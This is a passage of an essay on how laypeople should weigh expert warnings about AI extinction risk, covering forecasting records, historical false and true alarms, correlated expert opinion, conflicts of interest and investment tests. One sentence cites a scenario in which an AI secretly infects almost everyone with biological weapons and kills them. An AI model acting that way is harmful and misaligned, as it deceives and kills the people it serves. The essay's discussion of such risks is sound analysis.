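Waiting until 2100 would hardly help show which group forecast better. If people are still here, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 97% and the superforecasters 99.62%, a ratio of 1.03, which would be only very slight evidence for the superforecasters' accuracy over the experts'. Some questions that will be answered in 2030 should be more useful. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while the superforecasters gave 1%.

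### Machines that kept arriving early

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021 the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked skilled forecasters to predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They expected the best MATH score a year later to be about 13%, but it was about 50%. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's next contest, and experts underestimated it even more. Expertise in AI therefore doesn't always improve forecasts, even when the question is only what AI will be able to do.

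More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions made since early 2025 with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

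Company leaders were the main exception, as they were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that somebody who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. He includes his own mistakes, such as predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% that September. The result supports Todd's own view, since he argued for fast progress before most people did, but anybody can check these numbers.

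Forecasts of AI's effects on society held up better. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. On this evidence, people who follow AI have underestimated the technology's progress but been about right on how slowly the economy responds. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted roughly this. However, eighteen months is a short test, and it covers only the period before AI could do most jobs.

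Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress may also have underestimated its danger, and a follow-up survey reported by Hadshar allows a rough check. When participants were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median AI expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The new question asked about extinction from any cause, so each group's two estimates aren't perfectly comparable. Assuming faster progress therefore made the superforecasters several times more worried, but still much less worried than the experts.

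### Hinton on radiologists, LeCun on language models

Hinton's most famous forecast was wrong. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology that year and still couldn't fill all their radiologist jobs, a shortage that would have been far worse if medical schools had taken his advice.

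Hinton told the *Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He was mostly right about image reading, which he understood. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 29% more cancers while doing 44% less reading. But he also gave career advice, which depended on things outside his expertise: what else radiologists do all day, how hospitals and insurers decide whom to trust with a diagnosis, and whether cheaper reading would lead doctors to order more scans.

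Hinton expected too much of AI in radiology and, it now seems, too little of it in general. Until about 2023 he thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he says he no longer believes that. Because he has erred in both directions, we can't tell from his past errors whether his current forecasts overestimate or underestimate AI.

In a January 2022 interview, LeCun also confidently predicted that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. Everybody knows this, but he thought a model couldn't learn it because he believed that no text explains it. Within about a year, OpenAI's chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves.

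In 2023 he offered a more general argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If the chance of error *e* is 1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has only about a 0.004% chance of being right. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Current models often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. One scored 94% on FrontierMath, which would be very unlikely if almost all long answers were wrong.

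LeCun has been right about important things as well. In 2016, when most successful systems learned from examples that people had labelled, he argued that machines would do most of their learning from unlabelled data, by predicting the missing parts. Language models mainly learn this way. In January 2025 he also predicted that within five years nobody "in their right mind" would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. He may yet prove right, although these models have improved a lot since then.

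These mistakes matter for the debate about risk because LeCun's calm rests partly on his belief that language models are a dead end. Someone who was reassured by that belief in 2022 should be less reassured now. LeCun also argues that engineers will be able to choose the goals of the machines they build, but his record on language models is weak evidence for or against that claim.

### Ozone, famine and DNA

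In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere unchanged. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

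Manufacturers spent years attacking Molina and Rowland's theory that CFCs destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. The loss was far greater than anybody had predicted, because the models had left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1995.

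Neither Rowland nor Molina was a specialist on the atmosphere when they started. Rowland had made his name in radiochemistry. But before publishing, they took their calculations to Harold Johnston, a stratosphere expert at Berkeley, and they set out a mechanism that other chemists could test in a laboratory. Their warning is the best precedent for taking scientists' warnings seriously, and it most resembles AI warnings that come with a checkable argument, such as Chan and colleagues' paper on automated research.

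The best-known false alarm came six years earlier, in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968). Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and predicted that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed several million people in that decade, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere, but world population has more than doubled since 1968, and food production has grown even faster.

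Ehrlich was roughly right about population growth but wrong about how farmers, plant breeders and governments would respond to it. New varieties of wheat were already spreading through India and Pakistan when his book came out, and India's wheat harvest rose by more than half between 1965 and 1970.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet Ehrlich that raw materials would not become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $1,000 worth of five metals. By 1990 the inflation-adjusted price of all five had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon was right about famine, but he was lucky about the metals. When three economists later ran the same bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, Ehrlich's side won about 61% of the time. A single bet is therefore a poor way to judge either man, though people still cite this one as proof that optimistic economists understand the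 world better than gloomy biologists.

Ehrlich's alarm also did harm, because fear of overpopulation helped to justify India's sterilisation campaign of the mid-1970s, in which officials pressured or forced millions of people to have operations. Decisions about whether to heed a warning should take into account the harm a false alarm can do.

In 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off from certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating, for example, a common gut bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. No disaster followed, and the US government relaxed its rules as evidence of safety built up. By the early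 1980s most of this research needed no special precautions.

The biologists had said that they didn't know whether a disaster was possible and wanted to find out before going on. They hadn't predicted one, so its absence doesn't make them wrong. James Watson, who had signed the original letter, came to think the whole episode was an overreaction, but he had the benefit of the later experiments. Hinton's remark that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" is a warning of the same sort, and the right way to judge it is by whether anyone knows if we can stay in control.

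### Rutherford's moonshine

Eminent scientists have also been wrong when they told people not to worry. In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus and won a Nobel Prize, told the British Association that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, was irritated when he read about it in *The Times*. He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits sets off others. Twelve years later, the United States used a bomb based on this reaction to destroy Hiroshima.

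Rutherford knew more about the nucleus than anyone alive, and he was right about the methods he knew. Physicists in 1933 split atoms by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. But he mistook the limits of known methods for limits on what anyone would ever discover. LeCun made much the same mistake about language models.

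Another physicist, Enrico Fermi, came closer to the truth but still nearly drew the wrong conclusion. Early in 1939, when Szilard was urging his colleagues to keep their uranium work secret, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi ran the first chain reaction less than four years later.

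Rutherford's mistake shows that reassurance from the leading expert deserves as much scrutiny as a warning, and that "nobody knows how to do this" can become out of date very quickly. It is not, however, a reason to believe the next alarm.

### Counting the false alarms

It is better to collect many cases and classify them by a fixed rule than to cite Molina or Ehrlich, because anyone can pick the one that suits their argument. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner attempted this in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late lessons from early warnings*. They searched books and articles for environmental and health scares that critics had called false alarms, and found 88. They then checked the evidence on each to see whether governments had acted to prevent a harm that later research showed was not real.

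Only four cases passed this test: the 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and the response to southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. Some were alarms that no regulator had acted on, and some involved a tradeoff between risks.

Finding four false alarms among 88 cases doesn't show that 95% of warnings are right, because Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics had already attacked rather than a list of all warnings. They also didn't count a warning as a false alarm if governments had ignored it or the science was unsettled, though ignored warnings can be just as mistaken and some of the unsettled cases may turn out to be false alarms. The agency exists to protect the environment and favours early action, so it had little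 reason to define false alarms broadly. The review does show that the critics' own list of false alarms was mostly wrong, which is a good reason to distrust the common claim that scientists constantly raise false alarms.

Nearly all of the 88 cases concerned particular chemicals, foods, drugs or diseases. Researchers can check a warning about a chemical by comparing illness among people who were exposed to it with illness among people who never were. They can't make such a comparison for superintelligence, so even if toxicologists' warnings had all been correct, that would be little evidence about whether Hinton's are.

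### Warnings that change what happens

When people act on a warning, the harm may never arrive, and the warning then looks foolish. Ozone is the exception because the damage became measurable before the Montreal Protocol took effect. NASA scientists have since modelled a world without the treaty, in which about two-thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. If governments had banned CFCs in 1975, the Antarctic ozone hole would not have formed, and people might now remember Molina and Rowland's warning about CFCs as a false alarm.

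Not everyone can use this excuse. Ehrlich can't claim that action prevented the famine, because he wrote that hundreds of millions would starve in spite of any crash programme begun at that point. Sometimes people also drop the precautions later, as the US government did with most research on recombinant DNA. If decades of work under looser rules still cause no disaster, it is reasonable to conclude that the original danger was small. Some warnings about AI say that action can't prevent disaster, while others say that it can. If a scientist says that AI will probably kill everyone unless governments act, and governments then do something, survival can't refute the claim.

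The cases people remember are also a poor sample. Suppose eminent scientists had issued 200 grave warnings in the past century and 20 had come true. If historians remember 15 of the successes and the five most embarrassing failures, a reader who knows only those 20 cases will think such warnings come true 75% of the time, rather than 10%. A reader who learns only about the failures, as people who list cases of the Nobel disease tend to, will underestimate the rate. The actual rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of warnings.

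Every prediction that humanity would die out by some past date was wrong, but no one would be alive to review the record if one had been right. These failures are therefore weaker evidence against extinction warnings than they seem.

Events almost never test expert advice on nuclear strategy. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes a book of the same name by the Harvard historian of science Benjamin Wilson, about the scientists who advised the American government during the Cold War. Wilson says many of them publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. In his account, they favoured developing new weapons without deploying them, which kept research funded.

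In 1968 the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin published a famous article in *Scientific American* opposing a planned missile defence system. Bethe had won a Nobel Prize the year before. Wilson found that their first draft had supported the system and that the magazine's editors steered them into opposing it. A later generation of scientists saw the two as models of independent experts who speak out, without knowing that both had contracts with weapons makers.

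Their argument may still have been sound. They wrote that an attacker could defeat the system with cheap decoys, a claim any physicist could check. The United States built a smaller version anyway and shut it down in 1976, within months of finishing it. Their wider advice about how to avoid a nuclear war is much harder to assess. Matias cites a review of the book by a naval officer, Michael Axel, who argues that nuclear weapons gave scientists unusual influence because governments use them so rarely that they had to rely on experts' speculation. No nuclear war has occurred since the advisers began their work, which is what one would expect whether their warnings kept leaders careful or they had exaggerated the danger from the start.

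## Whether the warnings are independent and free of self-interest

The 2023 statement on extinction had more than 350 signatories when it was released, but it is hard to tell how many of them reached their view on their own, or what any of them stood to gain by signing.

### What 350 names are worth

The classic argument for trusting large numbers of people is the jury theorem, published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. Suppose a group decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and each member has the same probability of being right, above one half and independent of whether the others are right. Among groups with an odd number of members, which avoids ties, the majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75%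 of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

Independence here means that learning one member of a group is right doesn't change the probability that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot can't guarantee this. Jurors who never speak still hear the same witnesses, and if a convincing witness lies, most of them will reach the same wrong verdict. Shared concepts and methods have the same effect.

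Suppose the evidence about AI is sound in 80% of cases, and each expert is then right 65% of the time. In the other 20%, the evidence is misleading and each expert is right only 40% of the time. Each expert is therefore right 60% of the time overall. But the majority of a huge group would be right only about 80% of the time, because when the evidence is misleading, adding more experts makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A list of signatories doesn't even show what the majority thinks, since it leaves out everyone who declined to sign.

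For numerical estimates, such as experts' p(doom), there is a formula. The effective number of independent opinions is how many fully independent opinions would carry as much information as a given group of correlated ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all make the same error. The formula comes from *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985).

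The formula follows from how far off the average of several estimates is likely to be. Suppose each expert's error has variance *v*, a measure of its typical size. The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *v*/*m*, because independent errors partly cancel. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, because averaging can't remove the error that the experts share. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

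| Number of experts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 350 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Twenty signatories with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth about 1.9 independent ones, and 350 with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 3.3. The effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, however long the list is. At a correlation of 0.3, the last 50 of the 350 names add less than a hundredth of an independent signatory.

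Treating correlated warnings as independent leads to absurd conclusions. If 20 warnings each had a likelihood ratio of 3 and all were independent, their combined ratio would be 3^20, or about 3.5 billion. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would have to become practically certain of it. If the 20 warnings are worth only 1.9 independent ones, the combined ratio is about 8, and the 2% rises to about 14%.

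Experts' judgments are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other researchers have found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and more than 0.8 in economics and sport. Experts can also agree because they are all right, so their forecasts may be more correlated than their errors. But if the *Time* staff's errors were as correlated as their forecasts, the 13 of them together provided only about as much information as 1.6 independent forecasters.

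Nobody can measure *r* for predictions of extinction, because that would require knowing the right answer. But AI researchers have made large shared errors on questions that have since been answered. For example, more than 1,000 of them forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and their median answer was almost 30 years too late. If their errors had been independent and fallen in both directions, the median of so many forecasts should have been much closer.

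The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated, which is never quite true. Broomell and Budescu cite the psychologist Robin Hogarth's finding that a group may gain more from an expert whose opinions differ from the others' than from the most accurate expert available. Adding one well-informed historian of arms control to a list of 300 machine learning researchers might therefore help more than adding 50 more researchers from the same field.

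### Gurus and their followers

Goldman considers an extreme case, a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose the guru's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3. A follower's agreement multiplies this by a second ratio, which is the probability that the follower agrees if the guru is right, divided by the probability that the follower agrees if the guru is wrong. A blind follower agrees either way, so the second ratio is 1 and the total stays at 3, even with a thousand such followers.

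A less devoted follower, who goes along with the guru 80% of the time whether or not the guru is right, also adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". But a colleague who would agree 80% of the time if the guru is right, and only 40% if he is wrong, doubles the ratio to 6. That colleague might have done separate experiments or looked hard for flaws in the guru's reasons.

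The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may treat experts as independent until they have evidence that the experts aren't. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same person.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, rejects Goldman's principle that opinions wholly dependent on someone else's add no evidence. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number, because people who all follow one person may have chosen that person well. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his example of people who trust the same weather forecaster. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who can predict it, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise. According to Alexandra (2014), in a review of *What to Believe Now*, Coady makes the same argument about climate change.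 Even if most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the evidence that humans are warming the planet, they are good judges of which colleagues to rely on, so their agreement is still evidence.

Goldman and Coady disagree less than they seem to. For Goldman, a follower's agreement adds weight only if the follower is more likely to agree when the forecast is right than when it is wrong. Coady's followers meet this condition because they would have abandoned a bad forecaster. Goldman's proof that agreement adds no weight still holds for followers who would have stayed with any forecaster.

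Bengio has known Hinton's work for decades, so his trust is evidence about how well Hinton reasons. A signatory who trusts Hinton because he won the Turing Award adds almost no evidence, since the public already knows about the award.

Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, proposes a simpler test: whether someone could have predicted the agreement. He imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, while millions of other people tell it from how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If Dawn thinks a chicken is female and the millions think it is male, an onlooker should consider the two about equally likely. Once one person has judged the strut, the onlooker can predict what all the others will say, so their millions of opinions together deserve only as much weight as one.

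A statement on extinction gains little weight when the staff of a charity founded to prevent extinction sign it, because their support is predictable. Acemoglu's signature on the economists' statement was more informative, because few people would have predicted it. Among skeptics, LeCun's lack of worry is also fairly predictable to anyone who knows his views on language models.

The order in which people speak can also matter. Suppose the first two researchers to speak publicly have studied the evidence and are alarmed. A third, whose own evidence is mildly reassuring, may reasonably conclude that they are probably right and join them. The fourth sees three alarmed colleagues and does the same, as does everyone after that. The public sees a long list of names that reflects only what the first two knew. Economists call this an information cascade. Richardson et al. (2025) point out that errors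 can spread along such chains, and that what an observer learns can depend more on who spoke first than on who is best at judging evidence.

Hinton's warning was in the news from early May 2023, and the statement on extinction appeared at the end of the month. Many of the signatories had been worried for years, but nobody knows how many of the others would have signed if Hinton had said there was nothing to fear.

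### Teachers, texts, funders and employers

The people who warn about AI have several influences in common that could lead them into the same errors:

- Hinton supervised Ilya Sutskever's doctorate, and both he and Bengio have taught many other leading researchers.
- Many people first met the argument for extinction in the work of a few authors, especially Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014.
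- Open Philanthropy helped pay for AI Impacts' survey, employed Joseph Carlsmith, and has funded both the Center for AI Safety and the Forecasting Research Institute.
- Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Paul Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon have all worked at OpenAI.

The experts who warn about AI risk have been watching the same few AI systems. This shared influence makes their warnings less reliable only if it misleads them. Climate scientists share temperature records, and that is no reason to doubt them. People with the same teacher can also disagree; LeCun, for example, worked under Hinton as a young researcher in Toronto but disagrees with him about AI risk.

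Sceptics have common influences too. Kapoor was Narayanan's doctoral student at Princeton, so their joint essays should count for less than two independent opinions. Economists who expect AI to spread slowly tend to reason from the same precedents, such as steam power and electricity, and they will all be wrong if AI turns out to be different. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. This works well on most questions, but it may explain why they thought an Olympiad gold by July 2025 so unlikely. Because they share this method, the 89 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament should count as far fewer than 89 independent judges of AI.

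Warnings count for more when people have different reasons for them. Hinton became alarmed because new systems reasoned better than he had expected. Hubinger is worried because his own team has no plan for aligning superintelligence. David Robinson is worried because of what he saw while writing OpenAI's safety reports. These reasons overlap, but even if Hinton is wrong about how well the systems reason, Robinson could still be right about how OpenAI works.

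### Who profits from fear, and who from calm

In September 2026, when Hubinger wrote that AI could kill everyone, Anthropic was a few weeks from a planned share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios, many people saw the post as either a public relations disaster or deliberate "fear marketing". Such a warning could work as marketing because it implies that the company's product is very powerful, which investors value. Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* that Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, had already called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that makes AI sound more capable and draws attention away from its ordinary harms. Wennerberg disagrees with Marx on this point and assumes that the researchers mean what they say.

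The share sale can't explain why Hubinger's colleagues and rivals had been giving similar warnings for years. In 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, which would be an odd way to promote the company. But Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, so it could benefit from fear of AI even if everyone who works there is sincere.

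Critics disagree about how the companies benefit. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There’s a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, also dismisses the insiders' warnings, but guesses that the companies are preparing to cut their spending and need an excuse. Marx's theory is instead that fear makes AI look like a better investment. If critics can find a selfish reason for a warning whatever the company plans to do next, finding one is weak evidence that the warning is insincere.

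Critics also accuse AI companies of issuing warnings to encourage regulation that would shut out their rivals. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. If complying with a licence cost $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 50%. Andrew Ng has accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with models that anyone can download and use for free.

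The investor Marc Andreessen compared the push for AI regulation to Prohibition, which Baptists supported because they thought drinking was wrong and bootleggers supported because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. The comparison is good, but the bootleggers' profits don't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. The profit motive also can't explain the warnings of academics like Bengio, who have no AI model to protect from competition. Andreessen had a financial interest too, since his firm invests heavily in AI and could benefit from less regulation.

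The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's effects on society, quotes a *Nature* editorial that argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment and an international race to build AI, and weakens the case for regulating the companies. Ng complained of nearly the opposite, that fear leads to too much regulation. Both could be right if fear leads to rules about imaginary future systems and distracts governments from existing ones, but critics can't simply treat the two complaints as supporting each other.

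The editorial also quotes Amba Kak, the institute's director, who objected that industry leaders use their open letters to decide whose expertise matters. She has a point, since the Center for AI Safety listed "AI Scientists" separately from "Other Notable Figures", and AI Impacts left the AI ethics conferences out of its survey. People who study how AI already affects workers, prisoners or welfare claimants know things about institutions that Hinton doesn't. Listening to them would improve forecasts of how society will respond to AI, though the forecasts might become more or less frightening. Kak's institute, however, competes for attention and money with the people who warn of extinction.

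Reassurance can also be profitable. Companies want customers and governments to trust their products, and investors want nothing to slow those companies down. LeCun worked for Meta for more than a decade and then founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, so he gains if people agree that language models are a dead end. Aidan Gomez, who dismissed the fears in 2023, sells language models to businesses.

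Goldman cites a study which found that 38% of non-profit-funded studies of new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to test more promising drugs, so bias need not explain the whole gap. But if funding usually biases research in favour of the sponsor's product, bad news from inside an AI company deserves extra attention.

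Charities and academics have interests too. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will struggle to detect this because all the experts they could ask belong to the same community. An AI safety charity would lose most of its donors if everyone stopped worrying about AI. Marx and Yudkowsky each had a new book to sell.

### When a motive matters

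A motive lowers the value of testimony only if it makes the person more likely to say the same thing when it is false. Suppose a chief executive whose company profits from fear has a 30% chance of warning of catastrophe if the danger is real and a 25% chance if it is not. The warning is then 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, which is its likelihood ratio. For a retired scientist with no financial interest, the chances might be 30% and 10%, a ratio of 3. For an employee who could lose a job by speaking, they might be 10% and 1%, a ratio of 10. All three ratios are above 1, so even the executive's warning is not evidence that AI is safe.

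Motives matter much less if other people can check the argument. When Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 25%, the public has to rely mostly on his judgement and honesty, so it is fair to ask about his shares. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, calculate how fast automated research might accelerate, and their arithmetic is right or wrong whoever employs them. Their employers are a reason to check which data they chose, but not a reason to reject the argument without checking it.

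Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, responded to Coxon's resignation in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He rejects the prediction of extinction within a few years, but defends Coxon against people who lied about how long he worked at Anthropic or called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus thinks Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies qualify him to describe what people there believe, but that some of his other claims go beyond his expertise. Coxon's politics would hardly affect either judgement.

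People don't always agree about whether a criticism is an argument or a personal attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker says he has mainly offered arguments for why AI may not be so dangerous, and denies making personal attacks. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". A reader who wants to know whether AI is dangerous can ignore most of this dispute and consider Pinker's arguments directly.

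Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a layperson with nothing else to go on should trust the other more. Almost every well-known person in the AI debate has something to gain, so this rule rarely settles whom to trust.

### Cowen's investment test

Tyler Cowen suggests judging people who worry about AI by what they do with their money. In a November 2023 column carried by Advisor Perspectives, he wrote that the risk of doom did not show up in market prices. Anyone who expected AI to end the world could probably profit from the turmoil beforehand by betting that share prices would fall, or at least give their money away while it was still useful. When he asked pessimists whether they had changed their investments, they almost always said no.

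In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen answered the obvious objection that nobody can spend their winnings after humanity dies out, which the journalist Tom Chivers had raised in similar form. He thinks most of the bad scenarios include frightening crises before the end, when share prices would collapse and people could collect. He recommends spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. A put whose fixed price is far below today's share price costs little and pays off only in a severe crash. Cowen compares it to an insurance policy, because buyers can't lose more than they pay.

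How well this insurance works depends on the kind of catastrophe. In one AI Futures Project scenario, which Wennerberg quotes, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then kills most of them within hours, leaving no time to sell anything. Suppose an investor estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe each year and expects a market crash to come first in half of those cases. The puts would have to pay 200 times their cost to break even on that danger alone, though they would also pay off in an ordinary crash.

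Others think someone who worries about AI should bet on rising share prices. Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints an essay that contrasts Cowen's test with this view, under the title "The end times portfolio is long". An AI powerful enough to be dangerous would probably make a lot of money first. Suppose someone expects a 60% chance that AI shares triple, a 30% chance that they stay level and a 10% chance that everyone dies. A $10,000 investment in those shares then has an expected value of $21,000, even if it is worth nothing when everyone dies.

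Some people who worry about AI safety also invest as if AI companies will do well. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that such people have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as to buy shares in the chip maker Nvidia. He took that advice and did well. Some of them also recommend options that pay off if the whole stock market rises sharply. He thinks the people who disagree with them about investing are those who think AI is a bubble, not those who think it will be wonderful.

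This reply works against Cowen's original demand that worried people bet on a fall in the market. It works less well against his newer proposal, because he says they can buy a few puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk* gives another reason few people make such bets. A bet needs a market with a clear outcome, and people who bet on a fall can lose money along the way even if they are eventually right. Puts also expire, so someone who expects a disaster sometime in the next 20 years has to keep buying new ones.

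Failing Cowen's test is weak evidence of insincerity, since many people who sincerely believe they should save for retirement never do. Cowen himself thinks the pessimists are too sensible to apply their probabilities to every decision they make. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose most of his family's wealth is much stronger evidence of what he believes than another person's lack of put options is of what they believe.

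Passing the test in Yglesias's way isn't very informative either, because an enthusiast who expects AI to cure cancer and a pessimist who expects it to kill everyone in 2040 might both own Nvidia shares today. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for the worried side that its view is so hard to tell apart from optimism. A pessimist who buys those shares also gains a financial interest in AI's success, which critics can hold against the next warning.

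## How to combine disagreeing experts and decide what to do

A reader convinced by Yudkowsky's arguments might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, then learn from a survey that the median AI researcher puts it at 5%. The survey doesn't refute the arguments, so it makes sense to stay at 90% if the arguments are as good as they look. But if people who know far more about AI than the reader are also better judges of those arguments, it makes sense to move most of the way to 5%. Philosophers and forecasters disagree about which is wiser.

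### Judging the arguments directly

Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to examine the arguments. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the quality of argument "mostly speaks for itself" and that explaining why experts disagree should be an afterthought.

Yudkowsky and Soares take the dispute as a sign that AI researchers don't understand what they are building, because experts on a mature technology don't disagree this much about how it works. They think practically every scientist in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would have agreed that nuclear war risked a global catastrophe. They find the confusion about AI alarming because companies train ever more capable systems without understanding how they work inside. In most fields such confusion would be reassuring,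 since people who are still arguing about basic physics can't build an atomic bomb.

The comparison with nuclear physics makes physicists sound more united than they were. In 1939, six years before the bomb, Szilard and Fermi still disagreed about how likely a chain reaction was. This supports the argument's main point, since it shows that experts can disagree about a danger that turns out to be real. But researchers would also disagree about a harmless technology that they understood poorly. And if nobody understands AI systems well, both Hinton's alarm and LeCun's calm are weaker evidence.

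Yudkowsky has also argued against what he calls modest epistemology, the policy of distrusting one's own reasoning because other people reasoned differently and felt just as sure. He compares it to a mistake about dreaming. People spend about a third of their lives asleep, and many dreamers believe they are awake, so someone who considered only their belief that they are awake might have to put the chance that they are dreaming at about 33%. That would be absurd, because a person who is awake has much more evidence than that belief. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who has studied probability and practised correcting their own biases also has extra evidence, and need not assume that they reason no better than everyone else who thinks they reason well.

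He does defer to some people. He once spent two months writing a lesson on a common error in reasoning, although his colleague Anna Salamon had heard his reasons and still thought they should improvise a class and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became much slower to disagree with Salamon once she had heard him out. This is a sensible way to learn whom to trust, but it requires finding out who was right, so nobody can use it to learn whose predictions of extinction to trust.

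### The case for deferring

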